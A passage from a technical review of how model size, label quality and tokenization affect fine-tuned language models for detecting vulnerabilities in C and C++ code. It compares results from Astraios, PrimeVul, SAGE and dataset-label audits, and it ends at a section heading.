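Researchers should choose the best setting on the validation set and use the test set only once. Shu and colleagues had 2,013 validation functions, and on a set that size the best of 15 models guessing at random would score about 52%. A small gain found in a sweep therefore needs confirming on new functions.

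Finally, they should repeat the best setting for each size with at least three to five random seeds, which change the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples. If the 70B model's training loss stayed above the 8B model's across those seeds, with each model at its own best learning rate and rank, that would support the claim that size causes under-fitting. If tuning the settings for each model closed the gap, the original settings would be the better explanation.

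## Tuned models of different sizes compared

When researchers tune models of several sizes on code-security data, the larger ones usually perform only slightly better than the smaller ones, and sometimes worse. Under-fitting is one possible reason, but the experiments below more often suggest others, such as models leaving questions unanswered. None of these experiments reports a separate search for the best learning rate at each size, so unsuitable settings could explain some of the large models' weak results, as they could for the 70B models of Shu and colleagues.

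### Loss and accuracy in 28 StarCoder models

*Astraios* (Zhuo, Zebaze and colleagues, 2024) tuned StarCoder, an open family of code models, at 1B, 3B, 7B and 16B parameters. It applied full fine-tuning and six methods that train only a small share of the parameters, including LoRA, at each size, producing 28 models. The training data were mostly code changes from GitHub with the developers' descriptions. The data had no vulnerability labels, so this was instruction tuning in the older, broader sense.

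Training loss and test loss both fell with every increase in size, whereas under-fitting caused by size would have made them rise. They fell even though LoRA trained a smaller share of the weights in the larger models, 0.11% at 16B compared with 0.32% at 1B. The runs lasted only 200 steps, so they don't show what happens in longer training.

Models with lower loss were better at writing code but not at detecting defects. The table gives the share of problems solved or functions classified correctly.

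| Task | 1B | 3B | 7B | 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions (LoRA) | 17.3% | 25.4% | 32.0% | 38.1% |
| Repairing Python functions (LoRA) | 3.3% | 11.2% | 21.7% | 27.5% |
| Defect detection (LoRA) | 44.2% | 44.9% | 49.1% | 32.0% |
| Defect detection (mean of seven methods) | 46.9% | 39.4% | 45.8% | 31.7% |

The detection test used 2,000 functions from Devign, an older dataset in which about 45% of functions are vulnerable. Calling every function clean would score about 55%, and none of the 28 models reached that. One 16B model scored 11%. It probably failed to give a clear answer to most questions. If it had answered them all yes or no, reversing its answers would score 89%, and a model with poor judgement could not be wrong that consistently.

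The drop at 16B is therefore weak evidence that larger models understand defects less well. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too little training data for this task.

### Tuned and prompted scores on new vulnerabilities

Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, trained on vulnerability labels, using 5,431 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul and an equal number of clean ones. Their test set has 25,536 functions, 646 of them vulnerable, taken from code changes made between October 2023 and October 2024, after the training cutoffs of the models they tuned.

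Li and colleagues applied LoRA at rank 64 to all the linear layers and added a layer that outputs a score for each label. This was ordinary classification training, not instruction tuning, because the tuned models output scores instead of writing an answer. The table shows balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Prompted | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 53.1% | 69.0% |
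| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 61.4% | 70.5% |
| WizardCoder 15B | 49.0% | 65.5% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 58.4% | 68.9% |
| Code Llama 7B | 49.9% | 69.5% |
| Code Llama 13B | 50.0% | 68.4% |
| Code Llama 34B | 51.6% | 65.7% |

Every tuned model beat every prompted model in this test, including GPT-4o mini, which had the best prompted score at 62.7%. The tuned models did so even though the comparison slightly favored prompting, because Li and colleagues tried eight prompt set-ups for each model and reported the one with the best test result.

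Li and colleagues conclude that performance generally rises with size, both with prompts and after tuning. The prompted results support this better than the tuned ones. The larger DeepSeek-Coder led the smaller one by 8 points with prompts but by only 1.5 after tuning. With 646 vulnerable functions, a difference of less than about 2.7 points between two models could be sampling error, if their errors are independent. The larger WizardCoder led the smaller one by more than that after tuning, 3.5 points, but the two also have different base models, StarCoder at 15B and DeepSeek-Coder at 33B.

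By contrast, the tuned 34B version of Code Llama scored 3.8 points below the tuned 7B version. It caught 52% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 63% for the 7B version, and correctly labeled 80% of the clean functions, compared with 76%. The idea that tuning suits large models less well has better support here than in the function-level results of Shu and colleagues, because the smaller Code Llama model had clearly learned something.

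In all three families, tuning added fewer points to the largest model than to the smallest. DeepSeek-Coder 33B and WizardCoder 33B scored well above the smaller versions before tuning, so the smaller versions were partly catching up. Catching up doesn't explain the result for Code Llama 34B, which scored less than 2 points higher before tuning and lower afterward.

Li and colleagues suggest that tuning overwrote more of Code Llama's general knowledge as model size increased. That would be forgetting rather than under-fitting, but they report no test of either. They used a learning rate of 0.00002 for every size, about a fiftieth of the best LoRA rate that O'Neill and colleagues found. Heavy overwriting seems unlikely at such a low rate, and too little learning more plausible. But they trained the models for ten passes through the data, or about 3,400 steps, which would partly make up for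 the low rate.

PDBERT, one of the smallest models at 125 million parameters, had the best tuned score at 71.3%, statistically level with DeepSeek-Coder 33B. Li and colleagues credit its success to its developers' pre-training it to predict which parts of a program depend on which others. They also updated all of its weights, so it differed from the large models in tuning method as well as size.

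The balance of the training data mattered far more than model size. Li and colleagues trained PDBERT and four other small models on the full PrimeVul data, in which about 3% of functions are vulnerable, and the models' balanced accuracy on the new vulnerabilities was 51% to 52%. When the training data had equal numbers of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions, it was 67% to 71%. Li and colleagues did not report this comparison for the large models.

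### Whether tuned models learn the flaw or the function's purpose

Tuned models scored 65% to 71% in this test, while the tuned open models of Shu and colleagues stayed near 50%. One likely reason is that the tests used different kinds of clean functions. Nearly all of those in Li and colleagues' test are functions that the security fix did not change, whereas Shu and colleagues used fixed versions of vulnerable functions. A model can separate vulnerable functions from unrelated ones partly by what the code is for, since functions that parse untrusted files, for example, may be vulnerable more often than functions that print a help message. Purpose doesn't help a model tell a vulnerable function from its fixed version, because both do the same job.

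Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, call reliance on this kind of shortcut the "Semantic Trap". They built two datasets that share the same 24,747 vulnerable C and C++ functions. One adds 19,418 fixed versions of these functions, and the other adds 19,418 unrelated functions. They kept related functions in the same split, so a test function's counterpart never appeared in training.

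They then tuned five models with LoRA and tested each on both datasets. The table gives balanced accuracy for Qwen3 8B, calculated from the published recall and false positive rates.

| Clean functions in training | Test with fixed versions | Test with unrelated functions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | 55.0% | 51.1% |
| Unrelated functions | 51.5% | 80.8% |

The model trained on unrelated functions scored well, at 80.8%, but could hardly recognise a fix. It flagged 97% of the vulnerable functions and 94% of the fixed ones. This failure is not apparent from F1 on the test with fixed versions, where the model scored 72.7% and the model trained on fixed versions scored 66.1%. However, 72.7% is only 0.9 points more than flagging every function would score.

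Training on fixed versions helped only a little. The five models scored 52.6% to 55.7% when tested on the same kind of data. With more than 4,000 test functions, those scores are above chance, so the models learned something about the fixes. Huang and colleagues also trained the models on step-by-step explanations that a stronger model had written after being given the correct label. The models then raised fewer false alarms but missed more vulnerabilities, and their balanced accuracy was 51.6% to 53.3%.

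All five models have about 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether a larger model would learn more about the flaw itself. But it does affect how to read the scores of Li and colleagues, because a larger model that did better on their test might only have been better at recognising risky kinds of function.

### Three sizes and five training sets

*Calibration Without Comprehension* used a test in which the code's purpose gives less help in detecting vulnerabilities. The test consists of vulnerable and fixed code from the Linux kernel, which the researchers checked by hand, and it keeps functions together when a flaw involves several of them. The researchers tuned Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 32B separately on each of five datasets, producing 15 models. The 32B model learned to reason from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

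Of the 834 code samples, 206 come from vulnerabilities published in 2025, after the researchers' estimated training cutoffs for most of the models. Each model judged every sample twice, once without a hint and once with one naming the type of weakness to look for. The table gives the share of correct answers on the 2025 samples, counting missing answers as wrong. Random guessing would score 50%.

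| Training data | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 51.5% | 49.8% (7B version) |
| Devign | 48.5% | 0.7% | 22.1% |
| LineVul | 51.0% | 44.2% | 47.6% |
| MegaVul | 38.6% | 46.4% | 26.2% |
| PrimeVul | 47.6% | 49.3% | 43.7% |
| VDISC | 47.8% | 49.8% | 24.8% |

The smallest model gained the most, 29 to 42 points, while the 32B model lost 2 to 28. However, the paper lists the untuned DeepSeek-R1 as a 7B model, so the loss may be partly due to comparing two different models rather than to tuning.

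Most of these changes come from how often the models answered. Qwen3 4B answered 32% of the questions before tuning and between 74% and 99% afterwards. The 32B model answered only about half of them after training on Devign, MegaVul or VDISC. Dividing each score by the share of questions answered puts the 4B model at 50% to 53% correct and the 32B model at 44% to 53%. The 8B model was right on 49% to 51% of its answers, excluding the version trained on Devign, which answered almost no questions. All of these accuracies are within sampling error of guessing.

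The training data changed which answer a model gave more often. Without a hint, the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on VDISC caught 97% of the 2025 vulnerabilities but cleared only 2% of the fixed samples. The version trained on PrimeVul caught none of the vulnerabilities and cleared every fixed sample, yet its accuracy was nearly the same.

Tuning did help the 32B model on a different task, naming the broad class of a vulnerability. It improved by 9 to 26 points, whichever dataset it trained on, while the 8B model got worse on every dataset. But 60% of the 2025 vulnerabilities belong to a single class, improper control of a resource, so a model could improve a lot just by naming that class more often. The baseline for the 32B model may again be the 7B version.

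The paper also mentions accuracy on the training data, which most studies of tuning leave out. On a balanced sample, accuracy was near chance on both the training and validation data, which means the models were under-fitting. The researchers attribute this to weak and biased labels. They don't say which models they checked, but all three sizes were near chance on new code, so a large parameter count is a poor explanation.

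### A plateau and a classifier on a frozen model

*SAGE* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared tuned models of different sizes within two families, Code Llama from 7B to 34B and Qwen2.5-Coder from 7B to 32B. It reports that performance levelled off as the models grew, but shows the individual scores only in a chart.

Their explanation is that the signal of a vulnerability is present inside the model but weak. They averaged the models' internal activations separately over vulnerable and clean functions. In the deeper layers, the difference between these two averages was less than 5% of the size of the overall average. Vulnerable and clean functions were easiest to separate in earlier layers, around layers 4 to 8 of the 32 in Code Llama 7B.

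SAGE leaves the language model's weights frozen and trains a separate classifier on activations from one of these earlier layers. It works in three steps:

1. It takes the activations for the last token of the code, which can draw on everything before it.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network, expands them into 16 times as many features and sets the weak ones to zero.
3. A classifier uses the remaining features to label the function.

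The autoencoder and the classifier train together. One part of the loss falls as the autoencoder better reconstructs the original activations from few features, and another falls as the classifier better predicts the correct labels. Without the second part, the autoencoder could discard the weak features that matter for security.

The table gives MCC for Code Llama 7B on two datasets of C and C++ functions and on PreciseBugs, which covers many languages and has a test set of code from after January 2023.

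| Method | BigVul | PrimeVul | PreciseBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tuning | 0.207 | 0.122 | −0.015 |
| Linear classifier, frozen model | 0.388 | 0.153 | −0.006 |
| SAGE | 0.787 | 0.238 | 0.105 |

SAGE did best on all three, and Shan and colleagues report that a 7B model tuned with it beat a 34B model with standard tuning. But their standard tuning seems weak. In the second row, a simple linear classifier on the frozen model beat it on BigVul and PrimeVul, although tuning starts from the same activations and can improve them. Standard tuning also cut each input to 512 tokens, while functions in their version of PrimeVul average 693 tokens. If Shan and colleagues tuned the larger models the same way, the plateau may come from the tuning method rather than from a limit on what larger models can learn.

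The SAGE paper also suggests that weak internal signals explain why large commercial models do poorly on this task. It tests GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 only by prompting, without access to their activations. These models are now about a year old. The paper also does not score patch pairs, so SAGE's results could partly come from recognising risky kinds of function.

### A 350M model trained by a 7B one

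Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Rumman, Islam and Rahman (2026), in *Cross-Corpus Evaluation of Generalizable Vulnerability Detection in IoT Firmware*, used it to detect vulnerabilities in firmware, the software built into devices such as routers. Their teacher was Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which they tuned first on general vulnerability data and then on firmware code that three experts had labelled.

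The teacher had an MCC of 0.69. A student with 350 million parameters, a twentieth as many as the teacher, reached 0.63, or 91% of the teacher's score. With false alarms limited to 0.5% of clean functions, the student missed 33% of the vulnerabilities and the teacher missed 27%. The paper does not state how many functions the test set contains, so the uncertainty of these scores is hard to judge.

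On this task, a 350M model has enough capacity for most of what the 7B model learned. The paper does not compare it with an identical model trained directly on the labels, so the smaller model may still need to learn from the larger one.

Rumman and colleagues also argue that data and training order mattered more than size, because their 7B model beat a 32B one. But the 32B model, which scored 0.44, was trained only on PrimeVul, so better data could account for the whole gap. Training a 32B model on the firmware data in the same two stages would be a fairer test.

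### Base models and instruct models

Developers often release both a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruct model, trained further to follow instructions. Which one is tuned could affect how much tuning appears to help. An untuned base model may not answer yes or no at all, so part of its gain from tuning would come from learning the answer format. An instruct model can already answer in that format, but tuning may undo some of its instruction training.

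No experiment in this section tunes both the base and instruct versions of the same model on vulnerability labels. All nine open large language models that Li and colleagues tuned were instruct or chat versions. Shan and colleagues list Mistral 7B as a base model and the other open models as instruct models, so comparing base with instruct models would also mean comparing different model families.

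The closest match is between the two 33B models in Li and colleagues' test, WizardCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, which started from the same base model but had different general instruction training. DeepSeek-Coder led by 3.1 points with prompts and by 1.6 after tuning on vulnerability data. This suggests that such tuning can reduce the effect of earlier instruction training, but the 1.6-point difference is within sampling error and the test doesn't include the base model. Tuning the base and instruct versions of Llama 3 at 8B and 70B would show whether the choice of version matters more for large models.

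### Size and the security of generated code

A model that writes better code doesn't necessarily write safer code. Zhuo and colleagues gave their 28 StarCoder models 40 programming tasks in C and Python in which known security mistakes are easy to make, and collected 20 programs per task from each model. Among the valid programs, the average share with a vulnerability was 29% at 1B, 25% at 3B and 7B, and 35% at 16B. They conclude that larger models are more likely to write insecure code, perhaps because they learn more from the insecure programs in their training data. But the share rose only at 16B, so the conclusion depends on those models. They did worse than the 7B models under all seven tuning methods, but all seven started from the same 16B model, so these are not seven independent comparisons. Forty tasks is also a small sample, since a model that makes a mistake once on a task will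 often repeat it in the other 19 attempts. The models date from 2023 and had no security training, so the result is weak evidence about how size affects the security of code from current models.

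## How labels limit what a larger model can show

A larger model that finds more real flaws will score higher only if the test's labels are right. In most datasets, the builders inferred the labels from code changes, and nobody has checked each one. Audits of some popular datasets have found that around half of the functions labelled vulnerable are harmless. Such errors can hide a difference between model sizes or create a false one, but they are unlikely to be the main reason that the open models in Shu and colleagues' study scored so close to chance.

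### From a security fix to a label

When a commit (a recorded change to a project's code) fixes a vulnerability, dataset builders usually label every function it changed as vulnerable before the commit and clean after it. Many also add functions the commit didn't change as clean examples. Labeling changed functions this way takes little effort, but it assumes that a security fix changes only faulty functions. Developers also rename things, add logging and adjust the code that calls the repaired function in the same commit.

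*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a case from Zstandard, an open-source compression library. The commit that fixed CVE-2019-11922 changed four functions, and BigVul, a widely used dataset of C and C++ code, labels all four vulnerable. Only one had the flaw, a missing check on the size of the output buffer. The commit just added debugging messages to the other three. Given a crafted input, the old version of the faulty function wrote one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer, while the fixed version returned an error. The other three functions ran without a fault.

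A detector that judged all four old versions correctly would score 25% on them. The three harmless functions also make misleading patch pairs, because their "vulnerable" and "clean" versions differ only in a debugging message. *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a BigVul entry for a resource-management flaw where the commit had only renamed some methods. It also reports nine "vulnerable" functions whose code had not changed.

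Shu and colleagues used the same labelling rule. They checked by hand whether their software had extracted the right code from each patch, and found 92% to 93% of 377 functions correct. This check didn't test whether the extracted code was vulnerable. Their dataset has 10,133 vulnerable functions from at most 4,466 CVEs, an average of at least 2.3 per CVE. Some flaws span several functions, but a ratio this high suggests that many labels mark incidental edits. The audits described here don't cover REEF, the collection behind this dataset, so its error rate is unknown.

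### Measured error rates

Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, reviewed 70 "vulnerable" functions from each of three real-world datasets and found 20% to 71% of the labels wrong. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, reviewed 100 such functions from each of three datasets. Ding and colleagues reviewed 50 each from PrimeVul and Devign, and took their figures for BigVul and DiverseVul from an earlier audit. The table gives the share of "vulnerable" labels that each audit rejected.

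| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Zhang and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2A | 71% | – | – | – |
| Devign | 20% | 76% | 50% | – |
| BigVul | 46% | 75% | 61% | 43% |
| DiverseVul | – | 40% | 35% | 11% |
| PrimeVul | – | 8% or 14%, by labelling rule | – | 1.5% |

D2A did worst with Croft and colleagues because its builders relied on warnings from a static analysis tool, most of them false alarms.

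The audits' results differ partly because the teams used different standards. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the function was relevant to the reported flaw, while Risse and colleagues accepted it only if the function caused the flaw. Experts also often reach different verdicts from similar evidence. The two teams agreed on 77% of the 70 BigVul functions that both reviewed.

In BigVul, Risse and colleagues traced 48% of the wrong labels to changes that the fix required in other functions, such as an extra argument in a call. Another 31% came from unrelated edits, and 21% from commits that the dataset's builders had wrongly identified as security fixes. In Devign, such commits accounted for 54% of the wrong labels.

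Zhang and Chen audited all 35,849 "vulnerable" labels in BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul by trying to trigger the flaws. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5, rebuilt the old software, wrote inputs to cause the failure, and ran the old and fixed versions. It confirmed 57% of the labels, changed 19% to clean and left 24% unresolved. To reject a label, the agent had to show that the disputed code had run under attack and explain from the source why it was harmless. Two of the researchers reviewed 581 of the cases without knowing the agent's decisions. They supported at least 90% of the confirmations and 92% of the corrections sampled from each dataset. The audit cost about $60,000, or less than $2 per function.

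These rejection rates are lower partly because so many cases stayed unresolved. The agent also confirmed a label if it could trigger any real defect in the function, even one unrelated to the reported vulnerability.

Another widely quoted figure, that 56% of labels are wrong, comes from *R+R* (Yadav and Wilson, 2025) but measures a different kind of error. Yadav and Wilson examined 68 functions from a vulnerability-repair dataset and rejected 38 labels, mainly because the listed weakness type didn't fit the code. With so few functions, the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 68%. Thirty of the 68 samples lacked code needed to understand the flaw or verify its repair, and only 21 were both accurate and complete.

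### How random errors shrink the gap between two models

Suppose a model's true accuracy is *a* and a share *n* of the test labels has flipped at random. The model scores a point when it and the label are both right, or when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *a*)*n* = *n* + (1 − 2*n*)*a*

The gap between any two models therefore shrinks to 1 − 2*n* times its true size. The table applies this to a large model with a true accuracy of 90% and a small one with a true accuracy of 70%. The last column gives the approximate number of test functions at which the gap equals its 95% margin of error, assuming the models' errors are independent.

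| Labels flipped | Large model | Small model | Gap | Test functions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 30 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 110 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 280 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 1,180 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No number is enough |

Audits find most label errors among the functions labelled vulnerable. Suppose a share *w* of those labels is wrong, every clean label is right, the two classes are equally large, and the model treats mislabelled functions like other clean ones. The gap between recall and the false positive rate is then multiplied by 1 − *w*. With *w* at 0.4, the two models would score 0.74 and 0.62, the same as with 20% of all labels flipped.

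In the function-level test of Shu and colleagues, a difference between two models had to exceed about 3.1 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. If 40% of the vulnerable labels are wrong, a true advantage of up to 5.2 points for the 70B models could have gone unnoticed, but a large advantage would still have been visible. The best score in their 7B-to-70B comparison was 51.9%, which would correspond to a true accuracy of about 53% at that error rate, and only about 56% even if 70% of the vulnerable labels were wrong.

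Wrong labels affect pairwise accuracy differently. When a function was never vulnerable, both versions are clean, and a perfect detector fails the pair because it correctly classifies both as clean. Its pairwise accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − *w*.

### Flaws that depend on code outside the function

A correct label can be impossible to work out from the function alone. Risse and colleagues judged 151 of their 300 functions to be vulnerable, but they could not confirm any of those flaws without information from outside the function. One of the functions, from Google's TensorFlow library, divides by a number called `num_splits` and crashes if that number is zero. Whether it can be zero depends on the callers, just as the danger in `set_score` depends on who chooses `i`. The researchers also took 90 functions labelled clean and, for 82 of them, were able to imagine surrounding code that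 would make the function unsafe.

A larger model might remember from its pretraining how a popular project such as Linux calls a function, but that wouldn't help with a company's private code.

This is a strict standard, since almost any C function can misbehave if its callers pass bad values. A model can also beat chance without being certain, because a function that lacks a check is more likely to be vulnerable than one that includes the check. CodeT5P's above-chance score on the dataset of Shu and colleagues shows that something in the code predicts the labels, though it may not be the flaw.

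### Errors that a model can learn

The noise formula assumes that nothing in a function predicts whether its label is wrong. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone. It reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, where the best published detector had 0.96, and 0.62 on Devign, where the best had 0.68, but only 0.11 on DiverseVul, where the best had 0.48. Word counts don't record whether a check comes before or after a write, so the classifier must have used other patterns, such as vocabulary that is common in frequently patched code.

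A detector can learn the errors in its training labels. Zhang and Chen trained LineVul, a detector built on the small model CodeBERT, on BigVul's original labels. Of its flags, 91% were correct under the original test labels but only 47% under the corrected ones. Their published scores imply that about 38% of its flags fell on functions that the audit had relabelled clean, although these made up less than 3% of the test set. If the errors were random, LineVul could not have flagged those functions so often. It had apparently learned to recognise functions that security commits tend to change, whether or not they are faulty.

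Errors of this kind can distort a size comparison in either direction. A larger model that learned the error patterns better would score higher without finding more flaws, while one that based its predictions on the flaws themselves might score lower than a small model that had learned the errors. The VulValidate experiments can't show which happens because they compare five small detectors of different designs, not language models of different sizes.

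Duplicates similarly raise scores by rewarding memorisation. *R+R* found 796 samples that appeared in both the training and test sets of its repair dataset. In its replication, the VulRepair model produced exactly the right fix 40% of the time. That fell to 9% when the researchers removed the duplicates from the training set, and to 13% when they removed them from the test set. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) warns that a model tested on part of its own training dataset can score well by memorising the dataset's quirks. If larger models memorise more, such tests will favour them.

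Correcting the labels and retraining did not clearly produce better detectors. On BigVul's corrected test, retraining raised F1 for four of the five detectors, including CodeT5, a small code model that rose from 0.61 to 0.70. But when Zhang and Chen removed the relabelled functions from the test, four of the five scored lower than they had before retraining, with CodeT5 down from 0.82 to 0.78. CodeT5 had become better at classifying the relabelled functions as not vulnerable, but it caught 70% of real flaws, down from 83%, perhaps because it had fewer than half as many vulnerable training examples. On DiverseVul, four of the five kept their gains, but none of the retrained detectors had an F1 above 0.25. Each result comes from a single training run.

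### Contradictory training examples

Wrong labels also affect what a model can learn. After removing comments and differences in spacing, Zhang and Chen found that 10.5% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable in their three datasets also appeared with a clean label. Most of these conflicts were between datasets, so merging datasets to get more training data can also add contradictions. Conflicts also arise within a dataset, for example when a builder labels a function clean because one commit did not change it, then labels it vulnerable because a later commit fixes a flaw that was already there.

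Contradictory labels can prevent a model from learning at all. Nearly half of the functions in D2A have an exact copy with the opposite label, and when Croft and colleagues trained LineVul on this dataset, its precision and recall were both zero. After they removed the conflicting functions from the training and test data, its MCC was 0.75. Duplicates inflated that score, and removing them in a separate test lowered MCC from 0.77 to 0.14, but the model had begun to learn. The initial failure looks like under-fitting, and LineVul has about 125 million parameters.

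A patch pair contains nearly identical code from before and after a patch, with the first version labelled vulnerable and the second safe. This is useful when the small difference between them is the fix. When the difference is a debugging message, the model learns that the message makes code safe. A larger model usually has more room to memorise wrong labels, so they are more likely to make it over-fit than under-fit, unless its training stops early or its settings are poor.

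### What cleaner labels changed

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to reduce these errors. They labelled a function vulnerable if it was the only one that a security commit changed. This rule alone would exclude all four Zstandard functions. They also labelled a function vulnerable if the National Vulnerability Database named it, or if the database named its file and the commit changed no other function in that file. They removed duplicates, put the newest commits in the test set and kept functions from the same commit in the same set.

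StarCoder2, with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68% when trained and tested on BigVul, but 18% on PrimeVul. Its pairwise accuracy fell from 35% to 2%. Cleaner labels explain only part of the drop, because PrimeVul also has a smaller share of vulnerable functions and is stricter about removing duplicates and splitting training and test data by date.

The remaining label errors are too few to explain such low pairwise scores. With 8% to 14% of the vulnerable labels wrong, a perfect detector could still get at least 86% of the pairs right. The best of the five open models got 3% right. If the larger models had been much better at recognising fixes, this much label noise would not have hidden it.

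With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 12.9% of the pairs right and 8.3% backwards, a net score of 0.05. Ding and colleagues also tuned GPT-3.5 on PrimeVul. It then got 1.2% of pairs right, down from 5.7% with examples in the prompt, and called both versions clean in 91% of pairs. Tuning hurt this large model even though the labels were fairly accurate. Under-fitting is one possible cause, but the researchers think the model picked up a bias from the training data, which had three clean functions for every vulnerable one.

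Huang and colleagues also doubt that a larger model would solve the problem unless the training method changed, though they did not test a larger model.

### Whether line labels carry a better signal

Shu and colleagues suggest that model size helped more at line level partly because the labels there are more informative. Arithmetic supports the claim about the labels. Functions in the line-level dataset average about 22 lines, about three of them vulnerable. If the line labels were independent, each function's labels would carry about 13 bits, compared with at most one for a yes-or-no label. The real figure is lower because vulnerable lines tend to be close together. The 6,513 training functions would therefore supply at most about 83,000 bits, compared with at most 16,126 from the function-level labels.

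Because the line-level prompt states that a flaw exists, the model also doesn't have to decide whether callers make the code dangerous.

Line labels also contain errors, because they mark the lines a developer changed. If a security commit renames a variable, every line with the old name counts as vulnerable. The fixes for about 2,000 of the 10,133 vulnerable functions only added lines, so those functions were excluded. That probably discarded some harmless edits, such as added debugging messages, but also real flaws that developers fixed by inserting a missing check.

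More informative training labels can't explain the largest effect of size. Llama 3 70B had the same few-shot F1 of 0.52 with and without tuning, so it could reach that score without training on the 6,513 labelled functions. The untuned model had line labels only in the three examples in its prompt. Code Llama had the same kind of prompt but did worse at 70B than at 7B, with and without examples. More informative labels are therefore not enough to make a larger model better.

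The Code Llama results do offer some support for the suggestion. The 70B version improved after training on the line labels and overtook the 7B version, though partly because the 7B version got worse.

Researchers could test this idea by training 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 on the same vulnerable functions with two kinds of label. One kind would list every vulnerable line, and the other would give only the half of the function, top or bottom, that contains the first vulnerable line. Both kinds would indicate that the function has a flaw, and every model would be tested on the top-or-bottom question. If the 70B model's lead over the 8B model were larger after training on the full line labels, the amount of information in the labels would be a likely cause.

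## Tokenizers, pretraining data and differences between model families

In line-level detection, Llama 3's F1 was higher at 70B than at 8B, with or without examples in the prompt, while Code Llama's was lower at 70B than at 7B unless the models were tuned. Shu and colleagues suggest Llama 3's new tokenizer and larger training set as causes but tested neither.

The tokenizer does not easily explain differences between model sizes, because both sizes in each family use the same one. A poor tokenizer could lower the scores of both Code Llama models, but it would have to hurt the 70B model more to explain why that model did worse than the 7B one. The same is true of any training data the two sizes share.

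### How a tokenizer cuts a line of C

Early vulnerability detectors split code into whole words. Most large language models use byte-pair encoding instead, as *Investigating Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2024) describes. This method starts with single characters and merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large sample of text into a new unit. It then repeats this merging step until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Most tokenizers first split the text by fixed rules, for example to stop merges from joining two words.

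Code Llama uses Llama 2's tokenizer, which has about 32,000 entries, while Llama 3's has about 128,000. Meta, which developed both families, took roughly 100,000 of Llama 3's entries from an OpenAI tokenizer and added the rest mainly to support languages other than English.

Both tokenizers should cut the corrected check in `set_score` into the same 11 tokens, shown here between bars:

```text
|if| (|i| >=| |0| &&| i| <| count|)|
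```

This split comes from applying the tokenizers' rules by hand, so running the tokenizers might give a slightly different result. The pieces are so common that even the smaller vocabulary should contain them.

Tokenizers differ in how they split indentation, longer names and numbers. Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024) found in *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* that the Llama tokenizer split 1000 into four digits, while GPT-4's split it into 100 and 0. In their comparison, a short Python program took 57 tokens with the Llama tokenizer and 40 with GPT-4's. Llama 3's count should be close to GPT-4's because its tokenizer reuses most of GPT-4's vocabulary. Across 30 programming languages, they found that GPT-4's tokenizer used 25% fewer tokens than Llama's.

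Vocabulary size is only one reason for the difference. The tokenizer of InCoder, another code model, has half as many entries as GPT-4's but produced sequences about as short, because its developers trained it on source code and let it merge text more freely.

### Sequence length and truncation

A tokenizer that uses fewer tokens for the same code lets a model read more code within a fixed token limit. At the average rates Dagan and colleagues report, 512 tokens hold about 1,380 characters of code with Llama's tokenizer and 1,840 with GPT-4's.

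That advantage probably didn't matter in the line-level comparison, because Shu and colleagues removed every function longer than 512 tokens. Even a prompt with three examples would contain only about 2,000 tokens of code, which fits in the context windows of both families.

Truncation did matter in an earlier experiment that came close to testing the tokenizer alone. *Exploring Software Naturalness through Neural Language Models* (Buratti, Pujar et al., 2020) trained the same small model design on C code with three tokenizers, then tuned each version to detect vulnerable functions from two projects in the Devign dataset. The table gives each version's accuracy when it read only the first 512 tokens and when it read the whole function in segments.

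| Tokenizer | Entries | Tokens per function | First 512 tokens | Whole function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 103 | 1,789 | 55.5% | 63.5% |
| Characters and C keywords | 135 | 1,469 | 56.2% | 61.5% |
| Subwords | 5,000 | 558 | 57.4% | 63.6% |

When functions were truncated, accuracy was higher with tokenizers that produced shorter sequences, though labeling every function as not vulnerable would have scored 54.5%. When the input held whole functions, character tokenization did as well as subword tokenization. The tokenizer seems to have mattered mainly because it determined how much of each function fit into the input.

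Even this experiment varied more than the tokenizer. Buratti and colleagues used different learning rates for the three versions, and the pretraining tasks also differed in the whole-function column, where the two character-based versions learned to fill in whole missing words and the subword version learned to fill in individual tokens. None of the vulnerability detection experiments covered here varied only the tokenizer.

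Chirkova and Troshin (2023), in *CodeBPE*, pretrained a 140-million-parameter model with several tokenizers. One of them could merge whole phrases such as `for i in range` into a single token, which made sequences 40% shorter. With this tokenizer, the model was worse at writing code but better at judging whether two Java functions do the same thing, the closest of the paper's tasks to vulnerability detection. That gain may also come from less truncation, because inputs were cut at 510 tokens and only 37% to 80% of the inputs for this task fitted, depending on the tokenizer.

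### Replacing Code Llama's tokenizer

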